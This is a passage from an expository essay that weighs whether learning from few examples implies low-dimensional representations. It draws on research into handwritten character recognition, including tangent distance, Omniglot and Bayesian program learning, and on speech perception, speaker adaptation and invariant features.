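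The experiment on Japanese characters mentioned earlier was a version of this test. In *The Canonical Distortion Measure in Feature Space and 1-NN Classification*, Baxter and Bartlett used 90,918 images of 3,018 printed characters. They trained a network to learn features from 400 of the characters, then used those features with a nearest-neighbour rule to identify all 3,018. The rule misclassified 7.5 per cent of new images. Another group had reached an error rate of 4.8 per cent on the same data with hand-chosen features and a specially adapted nearest-neighbour rule. During training, Baxter and Bartlett's network had treated the other 2,618 characters as a single class, so its features were never trained to tell them apart.

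This supports sharing features across characters, but it is not evidence about learning from a handful of examples, because the rule used about 27 stored images of each character. Print also varies much less than handwriting, although some of the images were badly degraded.

### Comparing images after small changes

Engineers can also build in the shared transformations by hand. In *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, Simard, Le Cun and Denker gave the example of comparing a thick, slanted 9 with two stored images, a thin, upright 9 and a thick, slanted 4. The 4 is closer pixel by pixel, so a nearest-neighbour rule gives the wrong answer. Their solution, tangent distance, lets each image change slightly in ways that don't affect which digit it shows, then measures the difference that remains.

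A row of five pixels is enough to show how this works. The numbers are amounts of ink:

| Image | Ink in each pixel | Squared distance from the new image |
|---|---|---|
| New image | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | |
| Stored image A | 0, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Stored image B | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |

The new image is A moved half a pixel to the right, but the ordinary distance (the sum of the squared differences) favours B. Tangent distance corrects this in three steps:

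1. Work out how fast each pixel changes as a stored image starts to move right. For A the rates are (0, −2, 0, 2, 0), because ink leaves the second pixel and enters the fourth. For B they are (0, −1, 0, 0, 1).
2. Add the multiple of these rates that brings the stored image closest to the new one. Adding half of A's rates gives exactly the new image, so A's distance falls to 0. No multiple of B's rates brings B any closer, so its distance stays at 1.
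3. Choose the stored image with the smallest remaining distance, which is now A.

Simard and colleagues also let the new image move. That lowers B's distance to 0.5, and A still wins.

A list of rates like this is a tangent vector. With several kinds of change, each image $P$ has several tangent vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $L_P$. The tangent distance between images $E$ and $P$ is

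$$D(E,P)=\min_{\alpha,\beta}\;\bigl|(E+L_E\,\alpha)-(P+L_P\,\beta)\bigr|^2$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ list how much of each change to apply. Finding the minimum only takes a small set of linear equations. The method replaces the curved path of a moving or turning image with a straight line, so it is accurate only for small changes. That is an advantage here, because a rule that ignored every rotation could not tell a 6 from a 9.

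For handwritten digits, Simard and colleagues allowed seven changes: horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, scaling, two kinds of stretching that can produce slant, and line thickness. They tested the method on 2,007 digits from American envelopes, using 9,709 stored examples.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, ordinary distance | 5.9% |
| Their best neural network | 3.3% |
| Nearest neighbour, tangent distance | 2.6% |
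| Two members of the team, by eye | 2.5% |

The same output map made fewer than half as many errors once the distance accounted for the shared changes, which agrees with the earlier numeral experiment by Geman and colleagues. When changes in line thickness were left out, the error was 3.3 per cent, so including them mattered a good deal. Simard and colleagues remarked that changes in line thickness would be meaningless for faces or speech, which is a reason to expect a shared representation within each domain but not across all three.

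This too relied on many examples, with nearly a thousand stored for each digit. But *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* (2013) conjectures that ignoring such changes is the key to needing few examples.

Tangent distance keeps all 256 pixels of each image and relies on a low intrinsic dimension instead of a short list of features. *Transformation Invariance in Pattern Recognition* (Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, 1998) explains that each kind of change adds at most one dimension, as with the shifted letter, so seven kinds add at most seven. This limit applies to copies of a single drawing. The class manifold of all handwritten 7s may have more dimensions, because people also draw them in different shapes.

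### Fifty alphabets and one example

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, in effect carried out the kanji proposal with handwriting and a single example of each new character. Their data set, Omniglot, has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, including Hebrew, Korean, Greek and scripts invented for television shows. Online workers copied the characters from printed alphabets with a mouse or trackpad, producing 20 drawings of each character, with a recording of the pen's path. A system can learn a representation from a background set of 30 alphabets, with 964 characters, and be tested on the other 20 alphabets.

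In the one-shot classification test, a participant sees one image of an unfamiliar character and picks out the same character from 20 images, all from the same alphabet and in another person's handwriting. Random guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time, and a simple comparison of where the ink lies in each pair of images is wrong 38.8 per cent of the time.

Forty people took the test, answering one question from each of ten alphabets, and were wrong 4.5 per cent of the time. Even this may overstate human error, because the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019, *The Omniglot challenge*).

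By comparison, people matching a stranger's face to ten photographs were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Premise 1, that people learn from few examples, is therefore much better supported for characters, where one example is enough, than for faces. Keeping the example in view does make the character test easier, because participants have to generalise from it but do not have to remember it.

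### From an image to a drawing program

Lake and colleagues also built a computer model to take the test. Bayesian program learning, or BPL, represents a character as a short program for drawing it. The model describes how a character comes about in four steps:

1. Choose how many strokes the character has, and how many movements each stroke contains. A stroke lasts from putting the pen down to lifting it, and brief pauses divide it into movements.
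2. Choose each movement from a library of 1,250 common shapes, with probabilities that depend on the previous movement, then set its exact shape and size.
3. Choose where each stroke begins. It can start at the beginning of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently of the others.
4. To draw one example, vary the shapes, sizes and positions slightly, shift and rescale the whole character, and put ink along the path.

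Steps 1 to 3 produce the program $\psi$, which defines the character. Step 4 produces the details $\theta$ of one drawing and then the image $I$. The probability of all three together is

$$P(\psi,\theta,I)=P(\psi)\,P(\theta\mid\psi)\,P(I\mid\theta)$$

The probabilities come from pen recordings of the background alphabets. These recordings show, for example, which movements are common, which tend to follow one another, and how much two drawings of the same character differ.

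BPL has only an image of a new character, so it has to infer how the character was drawn. It first thins the lines to a width of one pixel, which leaves a network of paths and junctions. A simulated pen then travels over the network until it has covered every path, usually choosing the straightest way through each junction. BPL repeats the tracing up to 150 times to collect possible ways of drawing the character, keeps the five most probable and adjusts them to fit the image closely.

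To decide whether a second image shows the same character, BPL keeps each program and changes only the details of the drawing. The match scores well if the program can reproduce the second image with the usual amount of variation, and worse if it needs unusual distortions. BPL also compares the images in the other direction, from the second to the first, and picks the candidate with the best combined score.

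BPL was wrong 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for people. Over 400 questions, that is about 13 errors against 18, so the two did about equally well. The best neural network at the time had an error rate of 8.0 per cent.

Lake and colleagues then disabled parts of the model. Its error rose to 11.0 per cent when they tripled the expected variation between drawings of one character, and to 14.0 per cent when they represented every character as one continuous stroke. The first result supports Baxter's starting point, because the model learned the expected amount of variation from other characters and applied it to new ones.

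In other ways BPL is a rival to Baxter's account. It represents each image as a structure with a varying number of parts instead of a point in a feature space, and each comparison requires a search for the best fit instead of a simple rule. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) distinguish more generally between finding features that items with the same label share and building a model of what produced those items.

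Given one example of a character, BPL can also use its drawing program to produce new ones, and judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right only 52 per cent of the time. This does not prove that people use such programs to recognise characters, but Lake and colleagues cite earlier behavioural studies as evidence that people learn new characters partly by working out the pen movements. BPL misses some of what people see in characters, such as symmetry, parallel lines and the optional bar on a 7.

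### Networks that caught up

The simplest network that Lake and colleagues tested followed Baxter's scheme. They trained it to recognise the 964 background characters, then used its features to compare images of new ones. It converted each image of 784 pixels (28 by 28) into 3,000 features, almost four times as many. Its error rate was 13.5 per cent, compared with 38.8 per cent for the simple ink comparison. A representation can therefore help with new characters even if it has more features than the image has pixels, although the 3,000 features may have had a much lower effective dimension.

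Later networks were trained directly on thousands of small one-shot tests made from the background alphabets. A prototypical network, for instance, learns features on which the prototype rule works well. With one example of each character, the average that serves as its prototype is just that example, so the rule becomes nearest neighbour.

Published scores are hard to compare because many researchers made the test easier. Some drew the 20 characters from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart. Many also enlarged the background set by rotating each character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counting the results as new characters. The table gives error rates from the 2019 review by Lake and colleagues. "Enlarged" means the background set included rotated characters or other altered images.

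| | Same alphabet, 30 background alphabets | Same alphabet, 5 background alphabets | Same alphabet, enlarged | Different alphabets, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | | | |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | | |
| Simple network | 13.5% | 23.2% | | |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | | | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The network in the last row, from *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (2017), looks back and forth between parts of the two images. It made fewer errors than people or BPL, but its training included randomly stretched, slanted and shifted copies of the characters. Training on such copies is another way to supply the knowledge that Simard and colleagues built into their distance. The 2017 paper notes that BPL also had extra information, because it learned from recordings of pen strokes as well as images.

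*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) removed the need for altered images. Its network matches small parts of the two images and the relations between those parts. It did better than both people and BPL on the same-alphabet test, so one-shot classification of characters does not require a drawing program. But this network also compares structured parts, so its success does not clearly support representing a character as a single short list of features.

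The results with five background alphabets favour BPL more strongly. Its error hardly changed, while the prototypical network's error more than doubled. Lake and colleagues consider this the fairer comparison, since most people learn only one or a few alphabets. But people also have years of experience seeing things shifted, tilted and stretched, while a network trained from scratch has to learn these changes from 146 characters. Lake and colleagues accept that randomly distorted images might reasonably stand in for that experience, but they object to adding new classes of character.

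Training on a huge number of images does not guarantee that a network can handle these changes. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether general models that accept both pictures and text could recognise rotated characters, a task where guessing gives 50 per cent. On Omniglot characters, four models from the Qwen family scored between 50 and 57 per cent. They rejected nearly all the false matches but found at most 18 per cent of the true ones. On printed Times New Roman letters, GPT-5.2 scored 72 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The rotations went up to 90 degrees, well beyond the small ones Baxter had in mind, and the test is not the same as one-shot classification. But it shows that a very broadly trained model can still lack an invariance that people might expect it to have.

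### Are short programs low-dimensional?

A defender of low-dimensional representations can reply that a drawing program is itself a very short description. A 7 drawn in one stroke has two movements. Choosing each movement from 1,250 shapes takes about 10 bits, and each also needs ten numbers for its exact shape and one for its size. Five bits per number gives steps of about three pixels across the image. If that is precise enough, the two movements take about 130 bits and the starting point another 10. The image has 105 by 105 black or white pixels, or 11,025 bits, so the program is nearly 80 times shorter. The library of shapes also takes up space, but all characters share it, just as all tasks share the weights of Baxter's representation.

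The stroke model also gives a rough limit on the dimension of a whole class. In BPL, five control points fix the curve of each movement, and each point has two coordinates. The first movement of a 7 therefore takes ten numbers to describe, and the second takes eight because it must begin where the first ends. All 7s of this kind form a surface of at most 18 dimensions, whoever draws them, and a bar through the middle adds at most ten more. Real handwriting may vary in fewer ways than the model allows, since people who curve one line probably tend to curve the next.

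The reply is therefore right that each class has a low dimension, but Baxter's claim concerns a short list of features on which a simple rule can separate the classes. A short description does not provide that, as the example of interleaving two face measurements into a single number showed. The same is true of programs for drawing characters. If one person draws a plus sign starting with the vertical line and another starts with the horizontal line, the two images can be identical. But the programs list the movements in opposite orders, so their numbers differ almost everywhere, and a weighted sum of those numbers could give completely different results for the same sign. BPL recognises both versions because it searches through many ways of drawing each image. Much of its recognition depends on this search, which a linear rule does not perform.

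The short description also does not explain learning from one example, because the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive from description length is far too loose. BPL needs only one example because a single image shows almost the whole program, and BPL has already learned from the background alphabets how much another person's drawing is likely to differ. The prototype rule works with one example for much the same reason. So the reply preserves the idea that characters have compact descriptions and vary in few ways within each class, but it does not show that a few features and a simple rule are enough to tell all characters apart.

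## Speech: vocal-tract constraints, learning new words and adapting to voices

Recordings for speech research typically store 16,000 numbers per second, but the speaker produces the sound by moving a few parts of the body, chiefly the lips, jaw, tongue, soft palate and larynx, which phoneticians call articulators. Apart from noise and echo, the signal can vary only in the ways the articulators can move, just as a written character can vary only with the pen strokes that produce it. This is a physical reason to expect speech to be low-dimensional. Baxter's broadest claim was about speech, and it extended to some degree across languages.

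### Two resonances and ten vowels

The air between the larynx and the lips forms a tube that strengthens some frequencies more than others. The frequencies it strengthens most are called formants, numbered from the lowest up. In a tube of even width, 17.5 centimetres long and closed at one end, they lie at about 500, 1,500 and 2,500 hertz. Moving the tongue or lips changes the shape of the tube and shifts the formants. The first two formants place each vowel at a point on a plane, much as eye distance and nose length did for faces in Baxter's illustration.

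In 1952 Gordon Peterson and Harold Barney, of Bell Laboratories, published measurements of 33 men, 28 women and 15 children saying ten words that differ only in the vowel. These are their average first and second formants, in hertz, for seven of the words:

| Word | Men | Women | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| heed | 270, 2,290 | 310, 2,790 | 370, 3,200 |
| head | 530, 1,840 | 610, 2,330 | 690, 2,610 |
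| heard | 490, 1,350 | 500, 1,640 | 560, 1,820 |
| hod | 730, 1,090 | 850, 1,220 | 1,030, 1,370 |
| hawed | 570, 840 | 590, 920 | 680, 1,060 |
| hood | 440, 1,020 | 470, 1,160 | 560, 1,410 |
| who'd | 300, 870 | 370, 950 | 430, 1,170 |

The vowels within each column are well separated, but a child's "heard" has almost the same two formants as a man's "head", and a child's "hawed" is close to a man's "hod".

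If we use the men's averages for all ten vowels as prototypes and give each of the children's averages the label of the nearest one, only "heed" and "hod" are labelled correctly. If we first divide all the children's formants by 1.35, all ten are correct. This number has a physical meaning, because a tube's resonant frequencies are inversely proportional to its length, and 1.35 is the ratio between a tube of 17.5 centimetres and one of 13. A learner can get a good enough value from one known word. The second formant of "heed" gives a ratio of 1.40, and dividing by that also gives the correct labels for all ten vowels.

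This is a best case, because individual speakers scatter around these averages. Hillenbrand, Getty and colleagues (1994), in *Acoustic characteristics of American English vowels*, repeated the study with 50 men, 50 women and 50 children, and tracked the first four formants through each vowel. In their full report the next year, they found that vowels measured at a single moment overlapped more than in 1952. Adding each vowel's duration and the movement of its formants separated the vowels accurately. Two numbers per vowel are a good start but too few for a mixed group of speakers.

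### Rebuilding speech from fourteen signals or six

Phoneticians have also found that a few numbers can describe most of the variation in the shape of the vocal tract. In 1977 Richard Harshman, Peter Ladefoged and Louis Goldstein analysed the tongue shapes of five people saying English vowels, and found that two factors accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance. Shinji Maeda's model, based on X-ray films of French speakers, describes the shape of the whole tract with seven numbers: one for the jaw, three for the tongue, two for the lips and one for the height of the larynx.

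These counts describe shapes, and a shape could leave out something that listeners need. A stricter test is to reduce speech to a few articulatory signals, rebuild the sound from them and check whether the words survive. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Coding Speech through Vocal Tract Kinematics*, did this in four steps:

1. WavLM, a neural network trained on a large amount of unlabelled speech, converts the sound into 1,024 features, 50 times a second.
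2. Weighted sums of those features estimate the positions of six points on the lips, jaw and tongue. Each point has two coordinates, which makes 12 signals.
3. Pitch and loudness bring the total to 14 signals, or 700 numbers per second.
4. A second network turns the signals back into sound. It also receives a list of 64 numbers describing the speaker's voice, which stays the same throughout a recording.

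An automatic speech recogniser then transcribed the rebuilt speech of 39 new speakers. It got 5.4 per cent of words wrong, compared with 4.2 per cent in the original recordings.

*ARTI-6* (Lee, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reduces speech to six signals, taken from moving magnetic resonance images, that measure how narrow the vocal tract is at the lips, tongue tip, tongue body, tongue root, soft palate and larynx. Seventeen speech researchers rated how natural the rebuilt speech sounded on a scale from 1 to 5.

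| Speech rebuilt from | Signals | Words wrong | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | | 3.4% | 4.6 |
| Energy in frequency bands | 80 | 3.8% | 4.4 |
| Articulators, pitch and loudness | 14 | 4.8% | 4.3 |
| Six regions of the tract | 6 | 12.5% | 3.9 |

Reducing the number of signals from 80 to 14 adds few errors, but reducing it from 14 to six more than doubles them. The last row may understate how well six signals can work, because the images recorded the soft palate and larynx poorly. But the system uses a separate description of the speaker's voice, and its second network learned from hundreds of hours of speech, so it may fill in details that the six signals lack.

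The 14 numbers describe a single moment, so a word of half a second takes 350 numbers in this code. The timing between signals can also determine which word is heard. When Cho and colleagues altered a recording of "bay" so that the loudness rose 60 milliseconds before the lips opened, it sounded like "may". A rise 60 milliseconds later gave "pay". A simple rule applied to one moment at a time would miss this difference in timing.

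The code also works better for some languages than others. When the system was trained only on English, the word error rate for Spanish rose from 4.0 per cent in the original speech to 10.7 per cent in the rebuilt speech. For Mandarin, the character error rate rose from 10.7 to 31.3 per cent. Retraining the second network on several languages reduced the Mandarin rate only to 23.3 per cent. Cho and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the first half of the system, which they had left unchanged.

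Speech therefore has a compact description, more clearly than faces do. But, as with drawing programs for characters, this does not imply that a weighted sum of those signals can identify a word.

### What a child has heard before learning a word

Baxter's evidence for speech was that people learn a new word from a handful of examples. Most experiments on this test whether a child connects a word with an object, so the child has to remember what the word refers to as well as recognise its sound. In 1997 Lori Markson and Paul Bloom called one of several unfamiliar objects a "koba" while playing a measuring game with three- and four-year-olds. A month later, the children could still pick out the koba much more often than by chance. Younger children do less well. Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson found in 2008 that two-year-olds could work out which object a new word referred to, but had mostly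 forgotten five minutes later.

In the studies that *Incidental vocabulary learning with subtitles in a new language* reviews, adults needed anywhere from one encounter to more than 15 to learn a foreign word. Those who needed one had read the words, while those who needed more than 15 had only heard them. In the paper's own experiment, recognition improved by around 10 per cent with every four further exposures.

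For Baxter's purposes, the important ability is recognising a word in another person's voice, which infants develop gradually. Derek Houston and Peter Jusczyk reported in 2000 that infants of seven and a half months who were familiar with a word in one woman's voice recognised it in another woman's voice but not in a man's. At ten and a half months, infants recognised it in both. The younger infants behaved somewhat like the prototype rule did before the formants were rescaled.

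*Learning and Long-Term Retention of Large-Scale Artificial Languages* estimates that children hear between 3 and 12 million words by their first birthday, and the most common word at least 250,000 times. A three-year-old who learns "koba" in one session has therefore already had the extensive practice that Baxter's account of learning from many tasks requires. Unlike the examples in Baxter's account, these words reach the infant without labels.

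### A minute of an accent and twenty odd words

People also adjust quickly to a particular person's speech. In 2004 Constance Clarke and Merrill Garrett measured how fast American listeners responded to sentences in a Spanish, Chinese or native English accent. The listeners were slower with accented speech at first, but the gap shrank within a minute. *Processing of Degraded Speech in Brain Disorders* gives their sample as 164 people. *Linguistic Processing of Accented Speech Across the Lifespan* describes a similar effect with an invented accent that shifted every vowel, so that "witch" became "wetch". The review reports that after hearing a few minutes of a story in this accent, listeners were more likely to accept forms like this as real words.

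Some of the early improvement may not be due to the accent. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, people improved fastest over the first ten trials, and by similar amounts for native and foreign accents, which suggests that they were partly getting used to the test. Clarke and Garrett ran control conditions to rule this out. But *The Penefit of Salience* cites experiments in which French listeners did not adapt to an unfamiliar regional accent at all.

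An experiment with single sounds shows more clearly what changes. Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2003), in *Perceptual learning in speech*, mixed recordings of "f" and "s" to make a sound halfway between them. Dutch listeners heard 200 items and decided whether each was a real word. For one group, the halfway sound replaced the "f" in 20 words such as *witlof* (chicory). Since *witlos* is not a word, these listeners had reason to take the sound for an "f". For another group, it replaced the "s" in 20 words such as *naaldbos* (pine forest). Everyone then labelled a series of sounds between "f" and "s". The first group answered "f" reliably more often than the second.

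The shift depended on hearing the halfway sound in real words. Listeners who heard it in nonwords gave responses between those of the two groups. In a second experiment, with 96 listeners, clear examples of "s" or "f" did not produce a reliable shift, either alone or combined with the halfway sound in nonwords.

In *Hearing is believing*, Cummings and Theodore tested how many words listeners need to adapt to a voice, using 400 Americans and a sound between "s" and "sh". The table shows how many times higher the odds of answering "s" were afterwards for listeners whose words had favoured "s" than for those whose words had favoured "sh".

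| Ambiguous words heard | Ratio of the odds | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | no |
| 4 | 2.7 | yes |
| 10 | 12 | yes |
| 20 | 39 | yes |

Cummings and Theodore explain the gradual increase with a Bayesian model, in which the listener combines the new examples with a prior about how people pronounce "s". If the prior counts for as much as $\kappa$ past examples with an average frequency of $\mu$, then $n$ new examples with an average of $x$ move the expected frequency to

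$$\frac{\kappa\mu+nx}{\kappa+n}$$

In one of their simulations, $\mu$ is 5,700 hertz, $x$ is 5,450 and $\kappa$ is 300. One odd "s" lowers the expected frequency by less than 1 hertz, and twenty lower it by about 16. The listener also comes to expect a wider range of frequencies, which shifts the boundary further. The model learns from few examples because the listener starts with a detailed expectation and only has to correct it.

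In Baxter's scheme, learning a new word requires a new output map but doesn't change the representation. Adjusting to a speaker seems instead to change the representation and keep the existing output maps. *Phonological abstraction in the mental lexicon* repeated the training with "f" and "s", then tested Dutch pairs comparable to "knife" and "nice", none of which the listeners had heard during training. The shift carried over to these words, so the listeners must have changed something that many words share. This is how 20 examples improved recognition of words they had not practised.

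The change can be specific to one speaker. In *The specificity of perceptual learning in speech processing*, Eisner and McQueen found no shift when the test sounds came entirely from a new speaker. Research on foreign accents shows a similar pattern. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension* reports that listeners reliably learn to understand one accented speaker, but that this learning transfers less consistently to other speakers. A fixed mapping from sound to features is therefore too simple to describe human listeners. A mapping with a few settings that adjust to the speaker would describe them better.

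### Eigenvoices

Engineers built such a mapping in the late 1990s. A speech recogniser of that period stored the typical sound of every part of every word or letter, which took thousands of numbers. Tuning all of them to a new speaker required a lot of that person's speech. Roland Kuhn and colleagues noticed that the numbers vary together, since someone with a short vocal tract has higher formants in every vowel. They collected the lists for many reference speakers and applied principal component analysis, as Sirovich and Kirby had done with photographs of faces. The resulting components are eigenvoices, and a new speaker's list $s$ is the average list plus a weighted sum of a few of them:

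$$s=\bar s+w_1e_1+\dots+w_Ke_K$$

The recogniser now has to find only the $K$ weights. In Kuhn and colleagues' test on spoken letters of the alphabet, published in 2000, adapting to one letter from a new speaker reduced errors by 16 per cent, and adapting to four reduced them by 26 per cent. Dividing formants by 1.35 uses the same idea with a single weight.

Here a short list of numbers does explain learning from one example, but the list describes how speakers differ, not how many features distinguish one word from another.

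More recent systems use learned voice codes to tell speakers apart. Cho and colleagues made a template for each of 107 speakers from ten short clips, then assigned every new recording to the most similar template. With their 64-number code, this identified the speaker correctly 92.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. Better features improved accuracy more than extra examples did. Using all the available training recordings for the templates raised the figure only to 94.6 per cent, while a code from a much larger network reached 99.8 per cent with the same ten clips.

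### "Rock" and "lock"

Japanese does not distinguish "r" from "l", and Japanese adults who learn English find the difference very hard to hear. In an early training study, Japanese speakers practised on artificial sounds between "rock" and "lock", with feedback after every answer. They improved on those sounds and on a similar series between "rake" and "lake". But, as *High or low?* recounts, they did not improve on natural recordings of such pairs.

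*The effects of high versus low talker variability and individual aptitude* describes a later study that used natural words from six speakers, with the two sounds in many positions. This time the learning carried over to new words and new speakers, though the gains were still partial. In a 1997 experiment by Ann Bradlow and colleagues, Japanese listeners' accuracy rose from 65 to 81 per cent after 45 training sessions, on a test where guessing gives 50. Native English speakers make hardly any errors on such words.

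The usual explanation for the success with six speakers is that hearing varied voices helps, as seeing photographs of a face from different days does. However, *High or low?* compared training with one speaker and with four for Greek adults and children learning an English vowel contrast, and did not find the expected advantage for four.

Japanese listeners can hear the acoustic difference between "r" and "l", but it has little effect on the features they use for speech. The two sounds differ mainly in the third formant. When Kuniko Miyawaki and colleagues played that formant on its own in 1975, so that it no longer sounded like speech, Japanese listeners distinguished its variations as well as Americans did. A few features are enough to tell the two sounds apart. In the 14 signals of Cho and colleagues, the tongue is further forward for "lock" than for "rock", and blending the two tongue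 movements turns one word into the other.

More examples do not help much with such a class. Suppose that, in the listener's features, "r" and "l" have averages 0.2 units apart, and each varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible threshold is wrong 46 per cent of the time, however many labelled examples the listener has had. The listener can do better only if the features change. In this simple picture, the 45 sessions that raised accuracy from 65 to 81 per cent moved the averages from about 0.8 to 1.8 units apart.

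People form these features very early. According to research that Norris and colleagues cite, babies at six months respond to differences between foreign speech sounds that they no longer respond to at ten months. *Embodied Speech* explains that a foreign sound that resembles a native one tends to merge with it, while a more distant one forms a new category more easily. This dependence on the native language limits Baxter's suggestion that a representation of words should work regardless of language. Like the other-race effect with faces, it also supports the premise that learning from few examples depends on features that already separate the classes. It doesn't support the idea that fewer features are better, because the Japanese listener lacks a usable direction for the third formant.

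### Ten minutes of labelled speech

Since about 2020, engineers have trained speech networks in a way that resembles an infant's first year more than Baxter's labelled tasks. They first train the network to predict hidden parts of recordings, using thousands of hours of speech without transcripts. They then train it further on a small amount of transcribed speech. Alexei Baevski and colleagues introduced a well-known example, wav2vec 2.0, in 2020. After training on 53,000 hours of unlabelled speech and only ten minutes of transcribed speech, it got 4.8 per cent of words wrong on clear recordings of audiobooks. This result also relied on a separate model, trained on text, to predict which words tend to follow one another.

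Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in 2025, extended this approach to more than 1,600 languages. One version can begin to transcribe a language it was never trained on after receiving a few transcribed recordings, though less accurately than languages it was trained on.

In the 2025 work on six articulatory signals, Lee and colleagues trained four networks to estimate the signals from sound, using the same 54 minutes of labelled recordings from one speaker. The correlation between estimated and measured signals was 0.62 for a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on many languages and 0.87 for WavLM. Since the labels were the same, the difference came from the first stage, before the networks were trained on these recordings.

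WavLM produces 1,024 features 50 times a second, or 51,200 numbers per second, which is more than three times as many as the recording itself contains. The output map from these features can still be very simple. Cho and colleagues estimated the movements of the articulators using weighted sums of the features, with the weights fitted to 75 minutes of one man's speech. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.88 with his measured movements. For new speakers, after a further linear adjustment for each speaker's anatomy, the correlation was still about 0.75. A few directions in this large space therefore follow the movements of the mouth closely, and a linear rule can find them.

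Researchers have only begun to work out what the other directions contain. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, averaged the features over each utterance, which removes most of the difference between words, and applied principal component analysis. In several networks, the component with the most variance varied with pitch and the speaker's gender. Other components varied with loudness, background noise and the second formant. Pitch is useful for telling voices apart but mostly a distraction for recognising words in English, so keeping only the largest components could again retain the wrong information.

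*Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (2026) separated information about the speaker from information about the words, then used 50 components to describe the speaker part for 1,596 people. The researchers chose 50 in advance, as Chang and Tsao did for faces, so it does not measure how many dimensions voices have. Neither study estimates how many dimensions separate the words, which is the number Baxter's claim depends on.

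## Whether learning from few examples implies a low-dimensional representation

Research on faces, characters and speech has not settled how many features people use to tell classes apart, so the case for low dimension depends heavily on Baxter's inference from fast learning. This is an inference to the best explanation. People learn new classes from few examples, and a short list of features would explain how, so such a list probably exists. The inference is weak if something else explains fast learning equally well. The main alternatives are a representation that ignores shifts and rotations, innate structure, examples that contain more information than they seem to, and prior knowledge of what form a class can take.

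### A letter in 100 positions

Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT proposed that people need few examples because the features they use to recognize an object stay the same when it moves, turns or changes size. *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity* (Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues, 2013) shows how a system could compute such features for an object it has seen only once.

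Suppose each image is a ring of 100 cells, each light or dark. Letter A is two neighbouring dark cells, and letter B is two dark cells with a light one between them. Each letter can appear in 100 positions. A learner that has seen each letter once and compares images cell by cell cannot identify a new letter that shares no dark cells with either example, because it differs from both in four cells. The learner therefore needs many more examples, up to one for each position.

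The alternative is to compute a signature:

1. Store a small pattern, called a template, in all 100 positions. Here the template is two neighbouring dark cells.
2. For each position of the template, count the dark cells it shares with the new image.
3. Sort the 100 counts, which removes the information about position.

Letter A always gives one 2, two 1s and 97 zeros, and letter B always gives four 1s and 96 zeros. So one example of each letter is now enough for all 100 positions.

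The method works because shifting the image to the right changes a count in the same way as shifting the template to the left:

$$\langle gI,\,t\rangle=\langle I,\,g^{-1}t\rangle$$

Here $I$ is the image, $t$ is the template and $g$ is a shift. The brackets mean multiplying two images cell by cell and adding the products. The learner must have seen the template in every position, but needs to have seen the letter in only one. The template can be a pattern unrelated to the letter.

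A representation that ignores position can still fail to distinguish different objects. If the template were a single dark cell, both letters would give two 1s and 98 zeros. Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, therefore look for representations that are both invariant and selective, meaning that different objects get different signatures.

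The signature in this example has 100 numbers, as many as the image has cells. With ten templates it would have 1,000, and one example would still be enough, so the method does not require a short signature. A signature can still be fairly short, because the number of templates needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of images to tell apart.

Someone who defends the low-dimensional view can reply that removing position does reduce a dimension. Anselmi and colleagues proved in 2013 that if a 10-by-10-pixel letter can appear anywhere in a 100-by-100 window, invariance to position cuts the number of examples needed to learn a linear rule by a factor of about 100. Their proof treats the invariant representation as having 100 dimensions instead of 10,000. For linear rules, this is close to Baxter's own explanation.

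Their experiment with computer images of cars and aeroplanes is harder to explain in this way. A nearest-neighbour rule classified the images by comparing raw pixels. One training image of each class was enough for good performance when all the images had the same viewpoint, lighting, position and size, but the task was much harder when these varied. Both cases used the same rule and the same number of pixels, so the improvement came from reducing the variation within each class, not from using fewer features.

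People generalise across some of these changes after seeing one image. In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) taught people to tell two unfamiliar objects apart using one picture of each, then tested them on altered pictures. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the object was shifted, rotated within the picture or shown against a different background, but it depended on the amount of change when the object was turned in depth or resized.

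Rotation in depth is also difficult for the theory. According to a 2015 news article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, templates work adequately for such rotation only if they show the same type of object as the one being recognized, since the front of a car looks very different from its side. Faces would then need face templates, which fits Baxter's treatment of each domain as a separate environment.

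Invariance therefore supports premise 3, that the representation handles the difficult part of the task, but removes much of the reason to believe premise 4, that the representation has few features.

### Chicks raised with one object

Fast learning is evidence that a good representation is in place when the first example arrives, but it doesn't show whether that representation came from evolution or experience. Studies of newborn animals can help distinguish these two sources, because researchers can control everything the animals have seen.

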